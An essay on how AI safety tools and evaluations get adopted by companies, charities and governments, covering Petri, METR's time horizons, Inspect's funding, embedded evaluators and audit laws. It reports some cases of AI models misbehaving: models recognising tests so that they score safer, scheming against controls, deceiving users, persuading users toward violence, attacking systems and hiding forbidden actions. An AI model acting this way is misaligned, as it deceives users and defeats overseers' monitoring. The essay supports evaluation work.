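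Unlike Lean or a vaccine, a tool like Petri has to be updated as new AI models come out. Lean's proof checker will still be correct after a year without changes, but if nobody updates Petri for that long, newer models may detect more of its tests, and the scores will probably make them look safer than they are.

### Why Anthropic gave Petri away

In Anthropic's first published results, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, with the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend. Anthropic noted that the comparison was uncertain because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested. A rival could still reasonably distrust the ranking, because Anthropic had built both the test and the top-ranked model.

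For version 2.0, Anthropic made the comparison more even-handed by using two auditors, one of its own models and one of OpenAI's, and three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each target went through 181 situations with each auditor, which produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well. Using judges from several companies reduces the risk that a model favours its own maker, but Anthropic still decided which situations to include and how to define a bad result.

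In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that also works on Inspect (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it wanted people across the industry to see the results as "neutral and credible". It compared the move to its earlier donation of the Model Context Protocol to the Linux Foundation, which also hosts the seL4 Foundation. The protocol is a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

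The transfer gives Meridian Labs control of the code and future changes to it. Anthropic still chooses which tests to run on Claude before a release and which results to publish, so a neutral owner removes only part of the conflict of interest. The announcement included no budget for upkeep, so Petri could face the same free-rider problem as Lean.

### An outside measure that ran out of hard tasks

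METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, developed its best-known test without support from a company's fellowship programme. It depends on donors, and told them in its progress report for June 2026 how their money made its studies possible (METR, 2026).

METR introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in March 2025. Its researchers give a model software tasks that would take a skilled person different amounts of time, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours.

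METR applied the measure to Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. METR (2026) drew on these estimates to assess Opus 4.6's abilities when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk. An upper limit is particularly useful here because a model that can't manage a project that would take a person a week probably can't carry out some elaborate forms of sabotage either.

A test can't set an upper limit on what a model can do once the model succeeds at the longest tasks. If those tasks take sixteen hours and a new model completes 90% of them, its time horizon could be thirty hours or three hundred. In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026).

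By this rough estimate, METR's software tasks were hard enough to measure frontier models reliably for about 15 months. The 38 tasks were only a quick check, but METR still found that Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions. In a separate research task, the model also made poor choices about which information mattered. METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR also relied on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 was roughly the advance it had expected, which shows how outside evaluators become more dependent on the companies they evaluate when their tests run out of hard tasks.

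METR continued to work with time horizons after that. But in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Companies have the same trouble with their own tests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated, meaning models now score too highly for the tests to distinguish between them.

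A public test can also lose its value when developers start to train on it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would improve a model's scores on public safety tests. These included tests like MASK, which measures deception, and HarmBench, which measures whether people can trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Training against a test is a good use of it, and perhaps the most direct way for outside work to change a model, but a high score is then no longer independent evidence of safety. The researchers therefore checked their results on a separate benchmark and with Petri.

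For a charity, the main cost may therefore come after the test is finished, when someone has to keep writing harder tasks and timing people on them. A task that takes a skilled person a week is expensive to calibrate, because METR or another evaluator may have to pay several people to do it.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors. *AI Safety Fund*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the four companies founded, gives the fund's size as more than $10 million. It lists the philanthropic donors as the investor Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations, without stating how much each gave. The fund is much smaller than Safeguarded AI or In Utero, but unlike them it had likely adopters among its own donors.

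The Meridian Institute, which is unrelated to Meridian Labs, ran the AI Safety Fund independently at first. It invited a group of researchers to apply for the first round of grants, which it announced in 2024 in Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The grants were for new ways to evaluate models, and the institute promised to make the results public.

The fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of models, which was practical because outsiders could get access to them. But this left out the models that companies use internally before release, where some of the most serious risks may first appear. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot study of those risks with help from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and described it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

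In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it would close, and the Forum took over the fund. The companies' own association now manages money for research into the dangers of their products. The philanthropic donors might have preferred another independent administrator, but one may have been hard to find for what remained of a $10 million fund.

The Forum named the second group of grantees in December 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 organisations had received more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each, after more than 100 had applied. Several of the projects could produce something a company might use:

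- Apollo Research, a non-profit when it began, was to build monitors that detect "scheming", in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own aims, from the agent's visible behaviour alone.
- SecureBio was to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm.
- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign was to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate a computer.
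- FAR.AI was to measure the "safety-adversary gap" in language models.

Others were further from everyday use, such as a University of Toronto study of how sanctions might regulate groups of AI agents.

The fund had asked for these proposals in late 2024, about a year before the Forum announced the winners. Some teams may have started well before the announcement, but a year is still a long time for selection if a test, like METR's software tasks, may give a firm upper limit for only about 15 months after it is ready.

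The Forum's page about the fund and its announcement of the second round don't include any example of a funded result that a member company now uses. A company may have used one without saying so, and the second round's grantees have had little time. Donors who hoped the companies' involvement would lead to quick adoption have no public evidence yet that it did. The companies contributed money without promising to test or adopt anything. A stronger arrangement would have had a team at one of them agree to try each result and publish whether it was useful.

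The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security. This may bring the research closer to what the companies need, but it may also favour problems they are willing to discuss over those that would embarrass them.

### Moving the evaluators into the building

By late 2026 companies were also letting outside evaluators work inside them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements the company signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week assessment of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

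Apollo had tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training in earlier joint work. The new arrangement resembles the posting of military officers to DARPA, except that here the outsiders move to the user. They can learn which tests the company relies on before they design another one. Apollo also received money from the AI Safety Fund, but its place at OpenAI isn't evidence that the company has adopted the monitors from the project the Fund supported.

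Evaluators who work this closely with a company may become reluctant to criticise it, and they need its permission to return. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science. OpenAI's terms include disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and a process for settling disputes. The most important term may be the evaluator's right to explain publicly what limits the company placed on the work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes.

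METR's recent work at Anthropic shows why this right is valuable. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed one part of an internal document, and the reviewers saw little else. Anthropic could have blocked the review but didn't remove anything from it. METR's staff had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

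METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that important evidence was missing. Readers have to take more of the second assessment on trust, though it probably rests on better information. METR's pilot study of four companies involved few important redactions, so more access doesn't always mean more secrecy. But how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is presumably more sensitive.

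Close contact with METR has changed Anthropic's risk reports. After METR reviewed the report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised it, and METR (2026) reviewed the new version. In May, METR (2026) recorded that Anthropic also planned to change its report on automated research. These revisions count as adoption, but only in a limited sense, because a company can improve its account of a risk without changing how it trains or monitors a model.

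Working inside a company seems worth the conflict of interest if evaluators can publish their conclusions and disclose what they had to leave out. Fully independent outsiders with only public access would increasingly be testing models with tasks that are too easy.

### If only careful companies adopt

A company that adopts a costly safety method may fall behind one that doesn't. Critics of purely technical safety research argue that, without regulation, such research could even increase the danger by slowing down only the companies that take it seriously.

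An example with invented numbers shows when adopting a safer method could raise the overall risk. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build the most powerful model. The chance of a disaster is 2% if the careful company builds it and 10% if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 6%. A new method halves the careful company's risk to 1%, but the extra work reduces its chance of building the model from 50% to 40%. The overall risk rises to 6.4% (0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10%). If the method took less extra work and the careful company's chance fell only to 48%, the overall risk would drop to about 5.7%. If both companies halved their risk without changing their chances of building the model, it would fall to 3%.

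The objection is therefore much stronger for expensive methods than for cheap ones. Using Petri costs little compared with training a model, and much less than delaying a release or refusing to deploy a model. Outsiders can also use it to test models from companies that would never volunteer. Anthropic ran its first Petri tests through the same public APIs that any paying customer could use, and the January results showed that xAI's Grok 4 deceived users unusually often.

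Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by showing rivals what is possible. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, in which Amodei lists steps that lost Anthropic money or political favour, including strict biological safeguards and support for a Californian safety law. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees about these losses but thinks that other considerations forced the company to act in several cases.

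The example of embedded evaluators gives some support to Amodei's theory. After Anthropic promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the November agreements but says they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord rather than that pledge, so government pressure may explain part of what looks like imitation.

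Even a careful company may retreat from a commitment that becomes too burdensome. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had revised its safety policy and dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A foundation can expect careful companies to adopt its less demanding results, and perhaps their rivals to follow, but it shouldn't count on voluntary adoption of a method that would noticeably delay the next model.

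### What companies keep to themselves

Companies may also use a result without telling anyone, or improve on it and keep the improvement secret. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a researcher at MATS, lists possible reasons. Customers may pay more for a model that seems safer than its rivals. A company may want to be the only one ready for stricter laws. It may also hide a method that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company isn't using it.

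Safety work also goes unpublished for more innocent reasons. Publishing takes time, and some results would help criminals get around a model's safeguards. The post's author thinks ordinary reasons like these probably explain most unpublished safety work, and describes parts of the argument as speculative.

Accounts differ on how much safety research frontier AI companies publish. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that the company didn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it did publish most of its work on the largest risks, while Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pressure against publishing such work. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategically important. Two Anthropic researchers said that staff could publish fairly freely but weighed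 the benefits against the effort, and one also mentioned commercial costs. These are mostly individual recollections from 2025 or earlier, so they can't establish how much the companies withhold now.

A charity has an advantage here because it can require researchers to publish the work it funds before any company sees it. Companies then can't hide the original method, but they can still hide what they learn from using it, such as which tests their newest models recognise as tests or how often a monitor misses a lie. Outside researchers need this information to keep a tool useful.

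In March 2025, the four companies agreed to share some information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. According to the post, the public description of the agreement doesn't appear to include methods for reducing the risks. A funder could ask for more in return for a free tool, such as a yearly statement of how the company used the tool and where it failed. Anthropic's donation of Petri would have been a good opportunity to start doing this.

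### Whether adoption reduces the risk

Anthropic probably uses more safety tools, and publishes more about them, than most of its competitors, so its experience is a useful test of how much adoption achieves. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that it doesn't know about. The argument rests partly on its alignment assessment, which includes Petri. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

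Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

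This result is discouraging for anyone who treats adoption as the goal. A company had used the tests on every model and published a long report, yet the best reason for reassurance was that the models' abilities were limited, and that limit is disappearing quickly.

The tools may still be useful. METR was judging how much confidence the evidence justified, not how much harm the tools had prevented. A test can help developers find and fix a fault even if it can't prove that no serious faults remain. METR's review was also fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own document.

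Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that finding a fault can lead to a fix. Their AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, and the best methods significantly reduced all ten. The improvement persisted in Petri's longer conversations and in models more than four times as large. The methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But researchers already knew how to measure these problems. If a model's behaviour during tests conceals a fault, its developers have nothing to train against.

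Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model, is trying to make such hiding harder. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates more on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that recent models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Unwritten thinking could also weaken Petri's check for test awareness, which counted only suspicions the model expressed.

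Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's routine tests hadn't prevented the incidents involving Claude. The interpretability team helped investigate what the models were "thinking" at the time, so its research had an immediate user in the same company.

Some of the team's newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. By DARPA's standards this would be a very successful handover. But Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Adopting them before they are fully ready is reasonable as long as nobody treats their use as proof that they work.

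The team's change of direction also affects what outsiders can usefully fund. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move towards immediately useful work a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both companies now have staff who are likely to notice a method that helps them within a year or so, but most ARPA-style programmes take longer than that to finish. A charity could still fund the slower effort to understand neural networks completely, which the companies have partly left. However, Anthropic's team found that problem very difficult, and fewer people inside the companies would be waiting for the results.

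## Inspect, safety institutes and audit laws: governments as adopters of AI safety research

Frontier AI companies can refuse any safety method that costs them too much, so governments are the other likely adopters. Governments can test models without having to sell them, and can pass laws that companies must obey. The best-documented government case so far, however, reverses the usual handover from philanthropy to government. A British government institute developed Inspect, a software framework for running AI evaluations, and non-profits and other governments then adopted it. Charities became involved later, when money for part of the upkeep ran short.

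### What Inspect does

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, released Inspect as free software in May 2024. The user guide, UK AISI's *Inspect*, splits an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset lists the questions or tasks, with correct answers or grading instructions. The solver determines how the model approaches each task. The model may answer straight away, reason step by step, criticise its first attempt, or work as an agent with tools. The scorer grades the result, sometimes with the help of another model.

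One example in the guide tests whether a model can track what people know. Noah leaves a patio, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to predict where Hannah will look for it. A researcher can run the same test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google by changing the model's name in a single command. Inspect also logs each run, so a colleague can check whether a failure came from the model or the test software.

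More dangerous tests need more infrastructure. If a model is trying to hack into a computer, the evaluator has to give it a sealed-off one, known as a sandbox. Every serious evaluator needs this kind of infrastructure, and many had built their own. Allaire complained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations kept their versions of common tests to themselves, which led to duplicated work and little outside checking.

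### Why Apollo gave up its own system

Apollo Research already had a framework that suited it and had used it to run tens of thousands of test samples. It tried Inspect for three months before deciding to switch. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains the decision. Apollo would lose control over basic design choices, wait longer for new features, and spend perhaps weeks rewriting its existing tests. But it expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken Apollo months to build, and it had found it painful to convert its tests whenever a partner used different software.

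The institute's staff impressed Apollo by often answering complex questions within minutes or hours and adding many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo came away confident that the team would maintain Inspect "for at least a few years". Continued maintenance matters to an adopter that plans to discard its own system, because going back would take a lot of work. A three-year research programme with a fixed end date couldn't easily have given Apollo the same confidence.

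METR also uses Inspect. In UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (June 2026), a member of METR's technical staff calls it "absolutely central" to the group's evaluations. METR has built its own cloud system on top of Inspect and contributes code back to it. Other government bodies have adopted both Inspect and its sandboxing tools. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect, up from just over 50 in late 2024, when UK AISI launched Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests. Over the same period, the collection grew from dozens of tests to more than 200.

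These figures come from the institute, whose publicity is unlikely to mention a group that tried Inspect and gave up. Still, Apollo and METR are demanding users with the skills to build an alternative.

Inspect had several advantages that a charity's grantee would usually lack. The institute needed the software for its own work, so the tool had a serious user from the start. JJ Allaire, who led the development, had worked on RStudio and Quarto, two popular free tools for data analysis and publishing. The institute also chose a licence that lets anyone use and change the code. Allaire (2024) says in *UK AI Safety Institute’s Inspect Testing Platform* that this was partly to build trust. A company probably finds it easier to rely on a government's test software than on a competitor's.

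Public money also eased the free-rider problem that Lean faces. If Inspect is worth more to the institute than it costs to maintain, the institute has reason to pay for it even if nobody else contributes.

### Who looks after Inspect now

Inspect itself appears to be actively maintained. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) shows 28 new versions between 1 July and 26 September 2026, about one every three days. The page still lists the institute as the author, and the code is still in the British government's online repository.

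Allaire has founded Meridian Labs, the non-profit that took over Petri. Anthropic describes Inspect as one of Meridian's tools, alongside Petri and Scout. Scout searches the records of AI agents' work for signs of cheating, software faults and other problems. The UK institute built it with Meridian, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped shape its features, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The institute's work sometimes overlaps with Meridian's, and several popular coding tests appear twice in UK AISI's *Evals*, the catalogue of ready-made tests, once in the government's collection and once in Meridian's.

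Anthropic didn't say who funds Meridian when it announced the transfer of Petri, and neither did the institute in its June post about Inspect. If much of Meridian's money came from AI companies, it would be less neutral than it looks. If the money came from the institute, a cut in the institute's budget could hit both the government team and its non-profit partner. A charity might be the best source of core funding, if it expected to pay for many years.

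Inspect Evals has had a harder time. Arcadia Impact, a separate organisation, maintained the collection under a contract with the institute from January 2025. Jay Bailey, the collection's technical lead, called the arrangement "pretty confusing" in a forum comment. In the autumn of 2025, Arcadia asked the institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, twice as many as it had. The institute offered £53,000 for three months, which would pay for only 1.2 staff because it now had to cover value added tax as well. At that rate the contract would have cost about £210,000 a year, or 0.3% of the institute's budget of about £66 million at the time.

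According to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, an appeal for donations, the team had at most two thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes within three days. Staff at the UK institute and CAISI reported that some tests crashed and others gave wrong results without warning. Some tests broke because an outside software library had changed.

A silent fault is worse than a crash because the evaluator may not notice it and may trust a misleading result. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can break into a company's network, but an update has disabled the tool the model needs to connect. The model fails every attempt, and the evaluator may conclude that the model is harmless.

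Arcadia asked for $50,000 (about £37,000) in bridge funding to maintain tests that two governments were using. Private donors with charitable money to distribute through the website Manifund provided the full amount. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, contributed $10,000 and argued that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000.

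Some of the work had even less secure funding. Anthony Duong, an independent programmer, planned to spend a few months improving Inspect and stayed for seven. Duong made 56 accepted changes to Inspect and related projects, and Meridian based two of its packages on this work. In the progress report *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, Duong mentions having worked unpaid for the previous five months while looking for longer-term funding.

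By November 2026 the collection had passed to Generality Labs, a London non-profit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks. According to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the team now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault, or keep a new test in their own repository and add it to a public register.

This is a sensible way for a small team to control its workload. But it leaves whoever writes a new test responsible for keeping it working, and that person may be a student who will soon have another job. Arcadia had promoted the collection as an alternative to unmaintained research code scattered among its authors' own repositories, and the register could slowly bring that problem back.

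This is a milder version of what happened to Avahan, where the government kept the core service going and let the community work shrink. The institute pays for the framework because its own staff can't work without it. The collection of tests also matters to many other people, and the institute has less reason to pay for all of it.

### Can a safety institute be a good adopter?

A researcher with a new evaluation method has good reason to take it to a safety institute, which employs people who can judge the method and can try it on unreleased models. The UK institute did this with Petri. CAISI has adopted a format that a group of outside researchers developed for recording evaluation results.

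*Reflections on AISI* describes the UK institute's influence from the inside. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote it in 2026 before leaving to start a non-profit. In the first days of the job, Irving helped check the wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. The institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model later drew wide attention in the British and other governments.

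Irving also describes research that began before anyone could use it. When the institute started studying how to control a model that might be working against its owners, no company had defences against such a model, so one team simulated them and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors of this kind, though Irving doesn't claim that the institute's research was the reason. An institute can evidently wait longer for adopters than most research programmes can.

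The institutes lack authority. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) praises the technical work of UK AISI and CAISI but notes that both operate voluntarily. If an institute adopts a better test for deception and uses it to find a serious problem in a new model, the company can still release the model. Companies also control how much access the institutes get. Irving acknowledges that some research, such as work that requires full access to the internals of the most advanced models, is easiest to do within a company.

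In the United States, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 for the government to evaluate new models' hacking abilities. Companies are to give agencies up to 30 days of access before release, though the order is formally voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

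CAISI's department therefore has a great deal of power, but that power doesn't help researchers much. They can't design an evaluation to satisfy officials who decide case by case, or predict whether a method will suddenly become essential or never matter. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework.

Capacity is the other constraint. Founders Pledge describes the UK and US institutes and the EU's AI Office as small teams that must grow quickly and rely on outside experts for their basic duties. Such a team may welcome a finished tool, but it will struggle with one that needs a full-time specialist. The dispute over £37,000 for Inspect Evals suggests even the comparatively well-funded British institute finds it hard to budget for routine maintenance, though that may have more to do with spending rules than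 with the size of the sum.

Government priorities can also change. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI a few months later. Both organisations survived and kept testing models. Founders Pledge nevertheless warns that political support for the UK institute has weakened, while Irving says that friction with the rest of government has in many ways eased because good results earned the institute more freedom. Neither source is neutral, since Founders Pledge was explaining a grant to defend the institute and Irving was encouraging people to apply for jobs there. Both could be right, because an institute can gain freedom within government and still lose the support of ministers.

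Inspect has some protection against this because anyone can copy the code, and other governments already use it. The UK institute also signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. A tool that several governments depend on is less likely to disappear after one election than an unpublished method that only the British institute uses.

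### When a charity pays for a government's tests

Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, made five grants totalling about $1.16 million in the first half of 2026 to help governments deal with advanced AI.

| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Evaluations of manipulation for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity |
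| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month task force on manipulation, also for the AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and media work in defence of Britain's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing evaluation results |

The largest grant followed promising work by FAR.AI, which had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI is now developing evaluations for a group of organisations that assists the AI Office.

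In the case of FAR.AI and Apart, Founders Pledge is only partly paying for its own adopter. The AI Office exists because of an EU law, which it would have to enforce with or without a charity's help. It has the authority to do so but does not yet have the tests. Founders Pledge is paying for evidence that a public adopter needs, much as the Gates Foundation paid for clinical trials of the meningitis vaccine before health ministries used it.

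The AI Office could still come to depend on this arrangement. New models may recognise old tests, so the office will need fresh manipulation evaluations every year, and a six-month task force can't provide them. If officials come to expect charities to fill such gaps, they will have a weaker case for a larger budget. A funder could reduce this risk by paying for the first set of tests on condition that the AI Office puts later ones out to public tender.

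The $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is a clearer example of a charity supporting its own adopter. It pays for opinion polls and press coverage meant to preserve the UK's safety institutions, rather than for tests. The sum is tiny compared with the institute's budget, so even a small chance of preventing its closure could justify the grant. But nobody will be able to tell whether the campaign made a difference, because if ministers keep the institute, they may have intended to all along.

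Private funding also exposes evaluators to criticism. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied much of AI safety's funding. A company that failed a test and faced a fine would have good reason to ask who had paid for the test. Charitable funding doesn't make a sound test unsound, but a regulator may have to prove that in court. The best protection is probably for the regulator to choose its methods openly and let the company's own experts examine them.

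### What the new laws ask companies to do

A law could supply the authority that the institutes lack. Three American states and the EU now have rules for developers of the most capable models.

| | Main duties | Outside assessment | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Companies must describe how they use outside assessors | The company, if it chooses to hire any |
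| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit | The company, if it chooses to hire any |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Presumably the company |
| EU AI Act (enforceable for these models since August 2026) | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep models secure | Expected in most cases under a voluntary code | The company, or the European Commission for its own checks |

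California's law creates little direct demand for new research. A company can write a safety framework and report incidents with its existing staff, and if it uses no outside evaluators, it mainly has to disclose that. Publishing the framework still has some effect, because a company that has publicly promised to test for a danger needs a test that works. New York's law adds a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026), which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

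Illinois goes further, requiring large frontier developers to get an independent audit every year from 2028. Its law is the first in any state to require annual audits of these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

None of the three state laws appears to prescribe a particular test. The EU's AI Act comes closer, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including attempts to make the model misbehave. The Act doesn't name Inspect or any other product, but using a widely used framework with a public record of its results is a natural way to show that a test was standardised. The maximum penalties are also much larger than under the state laws, at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever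 is higher.

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which generally calls for qualified independent evaluators. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already judged safe, and for a company that has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception may let companies go without an evaluator while qualified ones are scarce, so each competent team that a charity helps to establish makes the exception harder to use.

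Law can also create demand for tests that companies wouldn't have asked for. Founders Pledge found that Google was the only major developer to track manipulation as a formal category in its published safety framework, so a manipulation test would have had only one likely voluntary adopter. The AI Office has to enforce standards on manipulation for every developer under the Act, so it now has an official use for the test, and several companies have a reason to care about the result.

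State laws are a less dependable source of demand because Congress could override them. A research team that designed its whole programme around the Illinois audits would add political risk to the scientific risk it already faces.

### Would audits pay for better tests?

*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had founded the non-profit AVERI to promote independent safety audits of leading AI companies. One economic argument for such audits is that evaluators, many of which still depend on donations, need a regular customer. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the organisation's 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and another 6% from that of OpenAI employees. These donations were unconditional, and Transluce had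 carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

An audit requirement could change this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight companies each paid $4 million a year for an audit. Evaluators would earn $32 million every year, more than three times the size of the AI Safety Fund. If they spent a tenth of that on new tests, they would have $3.2 million a year to replace the ones that models had outgrown. Auditors could also change their methods as models improved, whereas a purchase commitment would require donors to specify the product in advance.

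However, the money would go to the auditors, and the people who write free tools might get none of it. An auditor could run every test in Inspect, charge $4 million and contribute nothing to Inspect's upkeep. The free-rider problem would remain, although the tools' users would have more money. A state could deal with this by putting a small levy on each audit to maintain shared tools.

The main objection is that companies will buy the cheapest audit the law allows. Suppose one auditor charges $4 million to spend four months testing a model, and another charges $400,000 to read the company's documents. If either report satisfies the law, the cheaper one saves the company $3.6 million and is less likely to report problems. The thorough auditor then loses customers, so the demand for better tests disappears.

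Evidence from pollution control suggests that this danger is real and that governments can reduce it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

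The comparison with factories is imperfect because an inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again to check whether the first reading was honest, but nobody has an equally reliable instrument for deception in an AI model. There are also far fewer AI companies than factories, and few auditors to assign to them. Even so, paying auditors from a common fund would remove their most obvious reason to be lenient, and it would be cheap to arrange before 2028.

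A deeper problem is that an AI auditor may not be able to honestly certify that a model is safe. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's voluntary scheme for independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. Even METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk, so an auditor with less expertise would be unwise to declare a model safe.

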